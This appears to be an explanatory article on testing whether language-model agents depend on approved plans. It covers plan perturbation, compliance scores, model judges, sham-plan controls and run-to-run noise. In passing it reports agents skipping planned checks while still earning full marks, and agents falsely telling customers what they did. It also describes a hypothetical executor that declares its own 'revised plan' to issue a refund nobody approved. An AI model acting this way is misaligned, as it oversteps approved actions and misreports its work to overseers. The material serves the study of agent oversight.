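# Counterfactual plan perturbation as a test of whether language-model executors follow plans

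## What a plan perturbation test is

A plan perturbation test is an experiment on an AI system that works from a written plan. The experimenter changes the plan, keeps the task and everything else the same, and checks whether the system's behaviour changes in the way the new plan implies. The test is counterfactual because it compares what the system did with what it would have done under a different plan.

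Agents are language models with access to tools. The model itself only produces text, so surrounding software scans that text for tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format to run a function, such as looking up a record or sending a refund. The software runs the function and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next step. In many agents, a person or model called the planner writes the plan, and a language model called the executor receives it and carries out the task. An approved plan is an ordered set of steps that a person or an overseeing system has accepted and handed to the executor. A trajectory is the full record of one run, including the executor's thoughts, actions and observations.

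Take an online shop whose support agent handles complaints about damaged items. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, and a supervisor has approved this plan:

1. Verify the customer's identity.
2. Read the order.
3. Read the warranty record.
4. Issue a replacement.

The executor has one tool for each step. Steps 2 and 3 are reads, which retrieve information without changing the shop's records. Step 4 is a write, which changes the records and leaves the shop with one fewer kettle. Suppose also that the warranty tool finds records by customer account, so the executor doesn't need to open the order before the warranty record.

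### Why a good result is not enough

In most agent systems, the plan is only text in the executor's prompt. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied programming agents whose system prompt lists the steps for fixing a bug, and they describe such a plan as "advisory and without enforcement". At every step, the model chooses its next action based on its context, which contains the plan along with file contents, error messages and the model's own earlier notes. No software checks a tool call against the plan before running it. A developer could add such a check, but then the software would determine the order of the steps, regardless of how the model used the plan.

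The supervisor reads a four-line plan to avoid supervising every call, and expects that deleting a line will prevent the action it describes. If the executor would ship a kettle whatever the plan contained, deleting "issue a replacement" would not stop the shipment, and approving the plan would not amount to approving the work. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) describes the same expectation among people who have a model fill in a checklist or rubric before it decides. They expect to be able to steer the decision by editing the checklist.

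The supervisor cannot tell from the final result whether that expectation holds. Reads leave no trace in the shop's records, so an executor that skipped the warranty record and one that read it both end with a replacement kettle on its way. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how often successful runs contain violations. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated airline and retail customer service. A model judge checked every transcript for policy breaches, invented facts, false claims about what the agent had done, and neglect of the customer's wishes or questions. Depending on the model and domain, about 27 to 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes contained at least one violation. In retail, Mistral's success rate fell from 68% to 16% once a violation disqualified a run, which put it below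 Kimi.

A model judge makes mistakes, but Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline cases themselves and upheld about 94 to 95% of the verdicts. A more serious limit is that these are mostly breaches of standing policy and false statements to customers, rather than departures from a step-by-step plan. The range therefore indicates how much can go wrong without showing in the end state, and should not be read as a rate of plan-breaking.

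*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes a trace in which a customer with seven flight reservations asks the agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to find and cancel the duplicates. The agent cancels the right two and the benchmark awards full marks, but the agent never looks the reservations up again to confirm the cancellations, a step included in the plan used for scoring. The paper's title is a little unfair to the agent here, because the checking tool derived that plan from the task description to score the run, and the agent never received it. On four occasions, the agent did break a rule it had received, by writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. The trace is good evidence that end-state scoring misses skipped steps, but not evidence about how executors treat plans they have seen.

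Compliance scores compare the log with the plan, which would catch an executor that skipped the warranty record but would not show why another executor opened it. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, point out that a correct action may follow from the latest observation rather than from a plan made many steps earlier. If the order record mentions an active warranty, a competent agent will probably open the warranty record next, even without a plan.

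### Changing the plan and nothing else

A plan perturbation test changes the plan while keeping the task, the tools and the starting state of the records fixed. The experimenter runs the executor many times under the approved plan P and many times under a changed plan P′, then compares the two distributions of outcomes. Comparing single runs isn't enough because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so two runs from identical inputs can differ. Let p(a | P) be the probability that the executor takes action a under plan P. The action depends causally on the plan if p(a | P) and p(a | P′) differ.

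Suppose P′ puts the warranty record before the order. Hypothetically, the executor might open the order first in 95 of 100 runs under P and in 10 of 100 under P′. The change in the plan's ordering would then account for a drop of 85 percentage points. If the counts were instead 95 and 94, the executor would still match the plan just as often in the P runs, but changing the plan's ordering would have had no clear effect on which record it opened first.

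A change of this kind is an intervention in the sense of Judea Pearl's formal theory of causation. Intervening on a variable means setting its value directly, overriding whatever normally determines it, and letting everything downstream run as usual. Pearl writes this as do(X = x) to distinguish it from observing that X has the value x. *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) uses this notation for replacing one step of an agent's reasoning and re-running the agent from there. Replacing the plan with P′ is then do(plan = P′).

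The distinction matters because the planner and executor read the same task. If a complaint is about an order, a sensible planner will write "read the order", and a sensible executor would read it even without the plan. The plan and the actions would therefore match across thousands of logs even if the plan had no effect on the executor. Setting the plan by hand removes its dependence on the task.

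Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, ran tests of this kind on simulated customer-service and office tasks. In one case, a retail customer wanted to change one order and cancel another. The executor, GPT-5.6 Luna, opened the order that needed changing in both runs under a plan that prioritized the changes, and the other order in both runs under a plan that prioritized the cancellation. In another case, the task was to choose a hotel in Paris, and the two plans differed by a single word, which put either the hotels' ratings or their prices first. Luna asked for prices first under both plans, and also with no plan at all. The runs under the prices-first plan would have looked like perfect adherence on their own, which is the kind of error that changing the plan is meant to expose. Two runs per plan are only anecdotal evidence, however.

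The change can take several forms, illustrated here with the damaged kettle. The experimenter can remove the plan, giving the executor only the complaint and the tools, or truncate it after "read the order". A corrupted plan contains an error, such as a step 3 that names the warranty record of a toaster the customer bought last year. A swap substitutes a different but equally valid plan, such as the one that opens the warranty record before the order. For a change mid-run, the supervisor waits until the executor has read the order and then replaces "issue a replacement" with "refund the purchase".

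Similar edits can serve a quite different purpose. *AgentPerturb* (2026), a benchmark of agent robustness, alters an agent's rough plan notes by dropping an essential step, misstating a tool's name, or burying the steps under at least 300 words of unrelated material. From the standpoint of robustness, the good agent is the one that gets the job done anyway. In a test of dependence, the same steadiness suggests that the edited text did not steer the agent. An executor that passes over the toaster and reads the kettle's warranty has served the customer well, and the plan did not control it at that step. (Perhaps it read the plan closely enough to notice the mistake. The action alone does not settle that.)

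The method grew out of work on models' written reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's step-by-step reasoning short, or put a mistake into it, and checked whether the final answer changed. They warned that reasoning can come before an answer without causing it. A plan can likewise come before an action without causing it. But a model writes its own reasoning, whereas an approved plan often comes from someone else, who wants the executor to follow it.

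### Four claims that come apart

Someone who reports that an agent "follows its plan" may mean any of these:

- The executor's actions match the plan.
- The executor's actions depend on the plan, so that changing the plan changes their probabilities.
- The executor's stated reasoning reflects what drove its actions.
- The plan improves results.

A perturbation test provides direct evidence about dependence. The published experiments give good reasons not to treat evidence for one of the other claims as evidence for dependence.

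How closely a model's steps match a plan does not reliably show how much the model depends on it. Liu and colleagues deleted the plan from the prompt of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix bugs in real code. Without it, the model Devstral-small still mostly worked through the plan's four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it, and validate the patch. Its logs match the plan well, but a good part of that match would occur without the plan. DeepSeek-R1 complied with the plan less than the other three models did, yet it fixed substantially fewer bugs once the plan was gone. The plan evidently affected its work in a way that comparing steps did not detect.

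Somov and colleagues measured a related gap. In one of their tasks, a model traces the variables of a short program line by line and then states the program's output. They changed a value in the trace and asked for the output again. Before any edit, the answers of the largest model, Qwen3-235B, agreed with its own trace 74% of the time. They agreed both before and after the edit only 16% of the time. The second figure can't exceed the first because it adds a condition, but that alone doesn't explain a 58-point drop. The drop is probably because the program was still in the prompt, and a strong model can work out the output from it. In these tasks the model wrote the intermediate structure itself and gave a single final answer, so the gap may differ in size for an agent given a supervisor's plan. Even so, an agent's agreement with its plan is not enough to show that it follows the plan.

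A separate problem is that an executor's stated reasoning may not reflect why it acted. Lanham and colleagues call reasoning faithful when it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". An executor can write "as the plan requires, I will now check the warranty" when a line in the order record actually prompted the check. It can also switch from a replacement to a refund because the plan changed, yet never mention the plan. Counting actions under the two plans would detect the dependence in the refund case, but it would not establish whether the executor's explanation is true in either case.

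Dependence on a plan also does not imply that the plan helps. Somov and colleagues found that having models write a query before judging a statement against a table raised average accuracy from 41% to 49%, although the judgement agreed with the query both before and after an edit in only about 22% of cases. An intermediate text can therefore help without reliably controlling the answer. Li and colleagues found nearly the opposite in their retail and airline tasks. Switching which record the plan put first moved the executors' first choice by 82 to 100 percentage points, but having a plan at all changed the task success rate by between −6.7 and +5.1 points, and every confidence interval included or touched zero. Those intervals are wide because there were only 15 retail and 13 airline tasks, so they do not rule out a benefit or harm large enough to matter in practice.

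## Scoring actions against plan steps

The easiest way to study adherence is surface matching, which leaves the plan unchanged and scores how well an executor's logged actions match its steps. In the online shop this is nearly trivial because each step has its own tool, so a run without a call to the warranty tool skipped step 3. Many agents work through general tools such as a command line or a web browser, so the scorer has to decide which step each action counts as. Researchers have used fixed rules that sort actions into phases, checks that the steps occur in order, and model judges that follow a written rubric.

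### Rules that sort actions into phases

Liu and colleagues wrote such rules for the bug-fixing plan in SWE-agent's prompt, whose phases are navigation (N), reproduction (R), patch (P) and validation (V). Opening or searching files counts as N, and editing the application's code counts as P. Writing or running a new test counts as R before the first code edit and as V afterwards. Running the project's existing tests counts as regression testing, which the standard plan doesn't include. Applying these rules turns each run into a string of letters.

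Let Φ be the set of m phases in the plan, and S the set of phases that occur in the run. The scores are:

- Phase compliance, the share of planned phases that occur at all: PPC = |Φ ∩ S| / m.
- Order compliance: POC = LIS(i₁, …, iₘ) / m. Here iₖ is the position at which the plan's k-th phase first occurs. LIS is the length of the longest increasing subsequence, meaning the most numbers one can pick from the list, left to right, so that each is larger than the one before.
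- Phase fidelity, which falls when the run contains phases outside the plan: PPF = m / |Φ ∪ S|.
- Overall compliance, the geometric mean: PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3).

In one of the paper's runs, which did not fix its bug, the agent wrote a test for the bug at step 1, first opened the relevant files at step 5, first edited the code at step 8 and first validated at step 10. The first occurrences of N, R, P and V are therefore [5, 1, 8, 10]. The longest increasing subsequence has three numbers (1, 8, 10 or 5, 8, 10), so order compliance is 3/4. All four phases occur, so phase compliance is 1. If nothing outside the plan occurs, fidelity is also 1 and the overall score is about 0.91. Another run, which also did not fix its bug, went straight from navigation to a patch and submitted it untested. Two of the four phases never occur and so have no position, which makes phase and order compliance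 both 2/4 and the overall score 0.63.

A missing phase thus lowers the overall score twice. The geometric mean is meant to stop a high component from compensating for a low one, but its effect here is mild. An ordinary average would give the untested patch a slightly higher score, 0.67.

The sorting rules also limit which order errors can show up. A new test counts as R only before the first edit, so R can never come after P. An agent that patches first and then reproduces the bug therefore appears to have skipped reproduction. Under the standard plan, the only order error that can affect the score is late navigation, as in the example.

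The labels look reliable. Two annotators labelled 320 actions without seeing the software's labels, and Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.99 across the annotators and the software. But the sample included only the first action in each planned phase, so it is weak evidence about actions that the software placed outside the plan. Phase labels are also coarse, so an agent that reads the wrong file is still labelled as navigating.

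Liu and colleagues scored 21,120 runs of SWE-agent with four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. The tasks were 497 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark drawn from real code projects, and 31 from the harder SWE-bench Pro. Each model worked under eight settings: the standard plan, no plan, two plans with a phase removed, two with added phases, one with the phases reordered, and the standard plan repeated every five steps. (The total matches one run per task, model and setting, plus two repeats of the standard plan.)

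Under the standard plan, Devstral-small went through the phases most consistently, although it also ran the projects' existing tests. GPT-5 mini also ran those tests and usually skipped reproduction. DeepSeek-V3 stayed almost entirely within the planned phases, with a fidelity of 0.99, but often skipped some or did them out of order.

Higher compliance was not associated with success for every model. For Devstral-small (p = 0.00001) and DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.032), runs that fixed the bug were more compliant than runs that failed. DeepSeek-V3 showed a difference in the same direction, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.60). For GPT-5 mini, failed runs were more compliant, though this difference was not statistically significant either (p = 0.285). This is probably because GPT-5 mini often skips reproducing easy bugs and follows the plan more closely on hard ones, so the difficulty of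 the bug affects both compliance and success.

Difficulty could just as well produce a positive correlation between compliance and success, because a run that stalls on a hard bug may never reach validation. Something like this happened on SWE-bench Pro, where compliance was 13% lower on average and the DeepSeek models in particular kept navigating and patching without reaching validation. A correlation between the two is therefore poor evidence that following the plan caused the success.

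### Checks that the steps occur in order

One set of rules covers every bug because the four phases never change. But when a model writes a new plan for each task, the scorer has to match individual steps. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had a model choose a style of planning, write a plan and pass it to a generic executor. The executor used the same model in the usual loop of reasoning, acting and observing the result. For each actionable step, software then looked for a logged action with the same intent and target. A run passed only if every such step had a match in the declared order, with extra actions allowed in between.

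The table gives the percentage of runs that passed, averaged over three repetitions. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household chores, and Mind2Web and WebArena are sets of tasks on websites.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Mind2Web | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| WebArena | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

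The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% across ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench Verified, but this omits Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench Verified, so the range should be 12–45%. The abstract's range also excludes WebArena, where the executors kept the order more often. The paper attributes this to short plans of 3.3 to 3.8 steps, but its table lists averages of 5.1 to 6.7 steps. By the table's figures, no model's WebArena plans were shorter on average than its SWE-bench plans, so short plans can't be the explanation.

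Within a benchmark, the pass rate fell sharply as plans grew longer. On ALFWorld, the executors kept the steps in order for 37 to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5 to 21% of plans with six or seven, and almost none with eight or more. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4's pass rate fell from 39% at four or five steps to 31% at six or seven and 10% at eight to ten.

Some of this fall comes from the scoring rule, because a run passes only if every step matches. If each step matched independently with probability q, a plan of n steps would pass with probability qⁿ. Taking the middle of each length range, q comes to about 0.81, 0.84 and 0.77 for DeepSeek-V4 on Mind2Web. These values are roughly constant, so an executor with the same reliability at every step would produce much the same decline. For Qwen on ALFWorld, q drops from 0.80 to 0.70 to 0.61, so that executor does seem to have done worse per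 step on longer plans. These estimates are rough because the steps aren't independent, but they show that a falling pass rate doesn't by itself mean that the executor loses track of long plans.

The generic executor may also have failed in some runs because it ran out of actions before finishing the plan, rather than because it disregarded the plan. Each run allowed at most 24 actions in the environment. Oota and colleagues also built executors in which software works through the plan, and on ALFWorld the version for fixed plans completed every step within its budget in only 54 to 73% of tasks.

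It is also hard to judge whether a free-form run kept to its plan. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71%, for a kappa of 0.35. The software's kappa was 0.31 with one of them and 0.34 with the other. The software is thus about as good as a second person, but neither is a reliable standard, so the percentages in the table could be off by a wide margin.

### Model judges with a rubric

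A model judge can handle plans and actions that fixed rules can't match, such as a step that asks the agent to find a reliable source. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the evaluation of an agent's log among several judges, one of which scores plan adherence from 0 to 3. This judge, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4, receives a definition of adherence, a description of the agent's architecture, one or two worked examples and a template for its answer. It has to cite where in the log each problem occurs.

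They tested the adherence judge on logs from a research agent in which experts had already marked the errors. Annotators classed 65 of the test set's 281 errors as failures of plan adherence. The judge caught 89% of those and correctly located 86%. Its scores correlated at 0.92 with human scores. Repeated runs on the same log agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement).

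The judge's weakness was its precision of 0.52, which means that only about half of what it flagged counted as an adherence error. Jia and colleagues suggest that the true figure is higher because the experts missed some errors. However, the published accuracy is consistent with counting only the 281 marked errors. If they counted this way, the false alarms were real errors of other kinds that the judge mislabeled as adherence errors.

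The rubric has another problem when the plan has been approved by a supervisor. Jia and colleagues' judge compares actions with the planned or *replanned* steps, and Oota and colleagues gave their judge a similar instruction. This is reasonable for an agent that manages its own work. But in the shop example, an executor could write "revised plan: refund the purchase", issue the refund and get full marks, even though the supervisor had approved replacing the item. To score adherence to an approved plan, the judge needs the approved text and an instruction to ignore revisions that nobody accepted.

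A judge also needs a plan in the log. Jia and colleagues could not use the adherence judge on two of their three sets of logs, because those agents recorded no explicit plan.

### Subtracting what the agent does without the plan

One of Oota and colleagues' ALFWorld plans, abridged, is to go to the countertop, take the mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine, and put the mug in. The executor did all of this in order, with one extra visit to a second countertop. But the task alone is enough to produce this match. The mug has to be picked up before it can be cleaned, and an agent that knew only that it had to put a clean mug in the coffee machine would probably have done the same.

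In Liu and colleagues' runs without a plan, Devstral-small still mostly worked through the four phases. GPT-5 mini kept to part of the workflow, often skipping reproduction, much as it had with the plan. The two DeepSeek models mostly cut their work down to navigation and a patch.

Liu and colleagues chart these runs as flows between phases and report no compliance scores for them, but the formulas give an idea of what they would be. An agent that had not seen the plan would score 0.93 if it went through all four phases in order and also ran the project's existing tests. It would score 0.63 for navigation and patching alone, which is little more than anyone must do to fix a bug.

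A simple correction is to score the runs without a plan against the same plan and report the difference. Let C₁ be the average compliance with plan P in runs that received P, and C₀ the average compliance with P in runs that received no plan. The excess is C₁ − C₀. For phase compliance, it has a direct interpretation:

excess PPC = (1/m) × Σₖ [p(phase k occurs | P) − p(phase k occurs | no plan)]

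It is the average amount by which the plan raises the probability of each of its phases.

Suppose the shop's executor carries out all four steps in every run with the plan. Without it, the executor still reads both records and ships the kettle every time, but verifies the customer's identity in only 20% of runs. Then C₁ is 1, C₀ is 0.80 and the excess is 0.20, all of it from the identity check. Using the raw score would mean crediting the plan with all four steps, when it adds only 0.8 of a step per run on average. Reporting the difference for each step as well as the average shows where the plan had an effect, and reveals any gains and losses that cancel out in the average.

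When C₀ is high, the excess must be small, because it can't exceed 1 − C₀. Dividing the excess by 1 − C₀ gives the share of the possible increase that the plan produced, which is 100% in this example. This ratio becomes unstable as C₀ approaches 1, so it is better as a supplement to the excess than as a replacement for it.

Oota and colleagues could apply the correction without new runs. They had already run the same executor on the same tasks with no plan, so they would only need to check each of those runs against the plan written for its task. Without the correction, we cannot tell how much of the 12 to 68% in the table is due to the plans. The plans may have had limited influence, since adding them changed the success rate by between −2.4 and +4.4 percentage points across the four benchmarks and three models. But a plan can change what an executor does without changing how often it succeeds.

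A clearly positive excess is evidence that giving the executor the plan changed its behaviour. An excess of zero is harder to interpret, because the approved plan may match what the executor does by default. In that case, an executor that would follow any plan and one that ignores every plan will produce the same logs, with or without the plan. Telling them apart requires a plan that differs from the default behaviour.

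### Low compliance and a large effect

Raw compliance can also make a plan look less important than it is. DeepSeek-R1 complied little, yet its performance fell sharply without the plan. DeepSeek-V3 showed a milder version of the same pattern, whereas Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini complied more and their performance fell only a little. The DeepSeek models' runs also became shorter and simpler without the plan, which Liu and colleagues interpret as settling on a patch too early.

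These models probably have a low compliance score and a fairly large excess, because they reproduced the bug or validated the patch some of the time with the plan and mostly did neither without it. Devstral-small would have a high compliance score and a small excess, because its habits already resembled the plan. Ranking the four models by raw compliance would then nearly reverse their order by how much the plan mattered. Even the excess could miss part of the effect, since a plan may change which files an agent reads or how long it persists without changing which phases occur.

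The plan also did some harm. Without it, each model fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it had not fixed with it. Much of this was chance, because the outcome for a given bug often changed across three runs under the standard plan. Only counting bugs with the same outcome in all three runs reduces the totals to 4 for GPT-5 mini, 4 for DeepSeek-V3, 7 for DeepSeek-R1 and 16 for Devstral-small. In these cases, the models had followed the plan's instruction to reproduce the bug, written a faulty test, and then repeatedly changed their patch to pass it. Without the instruction, they skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. Liu and colleagues also raise the concern that the models may already have known some of these patches from their training data.

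### Where reading the log is the better method

Surface matching needs only the log. Rules take almost no compute and a judge needs only a few model calls, so an operator can score every run, including those with real customers. A perturbation test needs many repetitions from the same starting state, which the shop can run in a simulation but not with a real customer's order.

Scoring actions against plan steps also shows where the executor deviated. A supervisor who learns that an executor opened the wrong record at step 3 can correct the case and perhaps reword the step, whereas a difference between two distributions of outcomes doesn't identify which past run went wrong. Sometimes the supervisor only needs to know that the actions matched the plan. If the shop must verify identity before shipping, a log showing that the executor did so satisfies the requirement, whether it checked because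 of the plan or out of habit.

Deviations from the plan are better evidence than matches about whether the executor's actions depend on it. When the executor could have taken a step but did something else, the plan did not control that action in that run, even if it influenced others. The logs can therefore help researchers choose which steps to perturb. If the executor often skips a planned step, the logs already show that the plan's control is limited. Perturbation is most needed for steps that the executor performs reliably both with and without the plan, because the logs can't show whether it is following the plan or acting from habit.

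## Choosing controls and the number of runs

Before editing a plan or seeing any results, the tester should decide what to record in each run, which runs to compare and how many runs to make. A tester who checks many outcomes and reports whichever one changed will eventually report a difference that is due to chance.

### Which outcome to record

Suppose the tester replaces step 4 of the shop's plan, "issue a replacement", with "refund the purchase". The most direct outcome is the first relevant action, here the first write the executor attempts. The final answer, the last message to the customer, is less direct because an executor can promise a refund without issuing one. Task success is the least informative about dependence on the plan. If a benchmark accepts either remedy, the success rate would stay the same even if the executor switched from a replacement to a refund in every run.

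But measuring only the first action can miss effects that build up slowly. Zhang and Guo (2026), in *AgentDiff*, reworded the questions given to agents and compared the agents' thoughts step by step with those in the original runs. In 1,800 runs of Qwen2.5-14B, rewording left the first action stable, but from the second step on, the thoughts drifted further from the original than they did after changes of layout. A sensible compromise is to use the first relevant action as the main outcome and the whole trajectory for secondary comparisons.

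Each run should then fall into one of a fixed set of categories, such as replacement, refund, refusal, tool error and other. Errors should stay in the data because the edit may have caused them. Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 on a set of 497 bugs. It wrote malformed tool calls in 349 cases when they deleted the reproduction phase from their bug-fixing plan, and in 413 when they instead added a closing summary of the changes. Dropping those runs would have discarded most of the data.

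Dropping errors can also hide an effect completely. For example, 100 runs under the old plan might give 80 replacements, 10 refunds and 10 tool errors, while 100 runs under an edited plan give 40 replacements, 5 refunds and 55 tool errors. Replacements make up 89% of the error-free runs in both sets, but their share of all runs falls from 80% to 40%. The full counts show that the edit caused tool errors rather than steering the agent towards refunds.

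### Four controls

Each of these comparison runs rules out a different explanation for a change in behaviour.

| Control | What the executor receives | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Identical repeat | The approved plan again, unchanged | Chance variation between runs |
| No plan | Only the task and the tools | Default behaviour |
| Sham plan | Text of the same length and packaging, with no usable steps | The effect of extra text in the prompt |
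| Paraphrase | The same steps in different words | Sensitivity to wording |

The no-plan control shows what the executor would have done anyway. But omitting the plan also shortens the prompt and removes any hint of a procedure to follow, so a difference between the plan and no-plan runs could come from those changes instead of the plan's content. A sham plan helps separate their effects from the effect of the content.

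#### Sham plans

Earlier tests of ReAct used a similar idea. ReAct is a prompting method in which a model alternates between written thoughts and actions after seeing solved examples in that format. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) replaced the thoughts in the examples with a placebo, a stock prompting phrase with no information about the task. On ALFWorld's household chores, the success rate rose from 27.6% to 30% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 23.3% to 36.6% for GPT-4, but fell from 44.7% to 41% for GPT-3.5-Instruct and from 56.6% to 30% for Claude 3 Opus.

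Verma and colleagues concluded that the content of the thoughts hardly matters. Claude is an exception, because its drop of 27 points is unlikely to be chance even with only 60 tasks. GPT-4's rise of 13 points on the same number of tasks could well be chance. The placebo also left the examples' actions in place, so a model could still copy the procedure from them. When both examples came from a different type of task, success fell below 7% for all four models. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the thoughts than about the procedure. It also gave none of these 2024 models an approved plan to follow.

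Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, tested handwritten plans against a sham control on retail tasks from τ²-bench. In the "Fixed" condition, the executor received a plan written for its particular task. In the "Sham" condition, it received shuffled words from the shop's policy, repeated or cut to match the plan's word count. Both texts appeared in the same wrapper in the system prompt. One real plan told the executor to find a larger water bottle and a brighter desk lamp, confirm both exchanges with the customer and then carry them out. Its sham counterpart contained stretches such as "new needs up receive payment could".

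They matched the runs by model, task and repetition number, which gave 265 pairs from four models and 23 tasks. The success rate was 7.17 percentage points higher with the real plans, with a 90% interval of 1.15 to 13.36. This is moderate evidence at best. If the estimate is roughly normally distributed, the more usual 95% interval would run from about −0.1 to 14.4.

Gains for individual models also varied widely around the average. The gain was about 13 points for DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Qwen-Turbo and 4 for Doubao-Pro, while Kimi did 1 point worse. Leaving out either DeepSeek or Qwen makes the 90% interval include zero. The pooled analysis excludes a fifth model, which never succeeded without a plan.

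The real plan and the sham had the same word count, position and wrapper, so none of those can explain the gain. But a sham that lowered the executor's success rate could make the real plan look more helpful than it was, so Zhang and colleagues also compared the sham with no guidance. Success was 1.89 points higher with the sham (90% interval −3.45 to 7.09). The shuffled words showed no sign of doing harm, but the interval includes a drop of 3.45 points, nearly half the plan's apparent benefit.

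Shuffled words also leave some differences uncontrolled. They can't be read as instructions and have no order, so the real plan might have helped partly because it was a clear list that encouraged orderly work, whatever its steps. The shop could test this with a coherent sham plan, such as four numbered steps for filing old invoices. Two texts with the same number of words can also have different numbers of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes.

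A more serious problem is that the real plans may have contained information an ordinary planner would not have. The plan for the bottle and lamp ranked the lamp's possible power sources and prepared for the customer to revise the request. Someone who had read only the opening message might not have known to do either. Zhang and colleagues did not record what information was available to whoever wrote the plans, so some of the gain may come from advance knowledge of the task. The experiment also measured task success, so it is evidence that the plans' content helped, which is weaker than evidence that the executors followed the steps.

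In 25 of the pairs, at least one simulated customer ended the conversation before the text reached the executor. Zhang and colleagues kept these pairs in the main analysis, and excluding them only changes the gain to 7.50 points. Such runs are fairly safe to exclude because the plan could not have caused the early ending. Excluding runs for something that happened after the executor saw the plan, such as DeepSeek-R1's malformed calls, is risky because the plan could have caused it.

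#### Paraphrases

An executor might react to a new plan's wording instead of its meaning. The shop can check this by rewording "issue a replacement" as "send the customer a new one". If the rewording changes the first write about as often as switching to "refund the purchase" does, the change under the refund plan is poor evidence that the executor understood the new instruction.

Zhang and Guo's results suggest that the check is worthwhile. Across 68 combinations of model, benchmark and prompting method, paraphrases and synonyms changed the final answer 19.69 points more often than equally large changes to order, layout or irrelevant context. But the size of this gap is doubtful. One small model wrote the paraphrases and another checked that they preserved the question, so some may have changed its meaning. When a second model rejudged a sample of the decisions, the gap was positive in only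 20 of 36 combinations. For Qwen2.5-14B, which was not among the original ten models, the gap averaged about 1 point or less. The study also reworded questions rather than plans, and an executor may be more or less sensitive to the wording of a plan.

An equally valid plan that differs in substance is a stricter comparison than any of these controls. Edits should also read naturally enough that their oddness doesn't affect the executor's behavior.

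### Measuring chance variation

Identical runs can produce different text even at temperature 0, where a model chooses its most probable next token. Rounding and the way servers group requests can change a token, which then affects the text that follows. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve agent configurations ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and temperature 0 did not remove the variation. In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". They went on to search different places, and only one fixed the bug.

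An average pass rate doesn't show how often individual tasks change outcome. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, compared first attempts under two settings that could differ only after that attempt. Even at temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) flipped between pass and fail. A tester who ran each task once under plan P and once under P′ could see a similar share of outcomes change even if the edit had no effect.

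Some of the variation between runs may come from the scoring. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up software, estimated how much by judging finished programs again without rerunning the agents. Scoring accounted for about a third of the variance between runs, although this share is very uncertain because each agent had only three runs. If a model judge scores the shop's trajectories, the tester should have it score some of the logs twice.

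#### Subtracting the noise floor

When the tester compares probabilities, chance variation makes the difference less precise but doesn't bias it. But when the tester counts the tasks whose outcome changed, every chance flip adds to the count, so the tester has to subtract a noise floor, the rate at which outcomes change between identical runs.

Take a single task that the executor completes with probability p under P and q under P′. Two independent runs under different plans disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs under P disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two under P′ with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of the two same-plan rates leaves:

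excess disagreement = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

If the tester repeats runs under both plans, the excess is zero only when the two probabilities are equal. With repeats under P alone, the excess would be (q − p)(1 − 2p), which is zero whenever p is 0.5, however much the edit changed the outcome. Modest effects produce only a small excess. For example, a fall from 85% to 75% adds just 1 percentage point of disagreement. The advantage of the excess is that gains on some tasks and losses on others don't cancel when the tester averages it across tasks.

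Repeated runs by Liu and colleagues show how much outcomes can vary even when the plan stays the same. Across three runs under the standard plan, the outcome varied for 19% of the bugs with GPT-5 mini, 35% with DeepSeek-V3, 38% with Devstral-small and 42% with DeepSeek-R1. Requiring consistent outcomes therefore ruled out about two-thirds of the cases in which a model fixed a bug only without the plan.

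Even the remaining cases may include chance results, because the models ran only once without the plan. A bug that a model fixes 20% of the time, with or without the plan, has about a 10% chance of going unfixed in all three runs with the plan and being fixed in the one run without it. Keeping only bugs with consistent outcomes also discards many that a model fixes about half the time, where a plan could most easily change the result. Repeating the no-plan runs would be better than filtering.

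They also compared the repeated runs using McNemar's test, which compares the number of bugs fixed only in one run with the number fixed only in the other. Chance alone should make those two numbers roughly equal, so a significant difference suggests that something else changed between the runs, such as an update to a hosted model. They instead took the significant differences as confirmation that the agents vary by chance. A tester can guard against changes between runs by alternating runs under P and P′ instead of finishing one set before starting the other.

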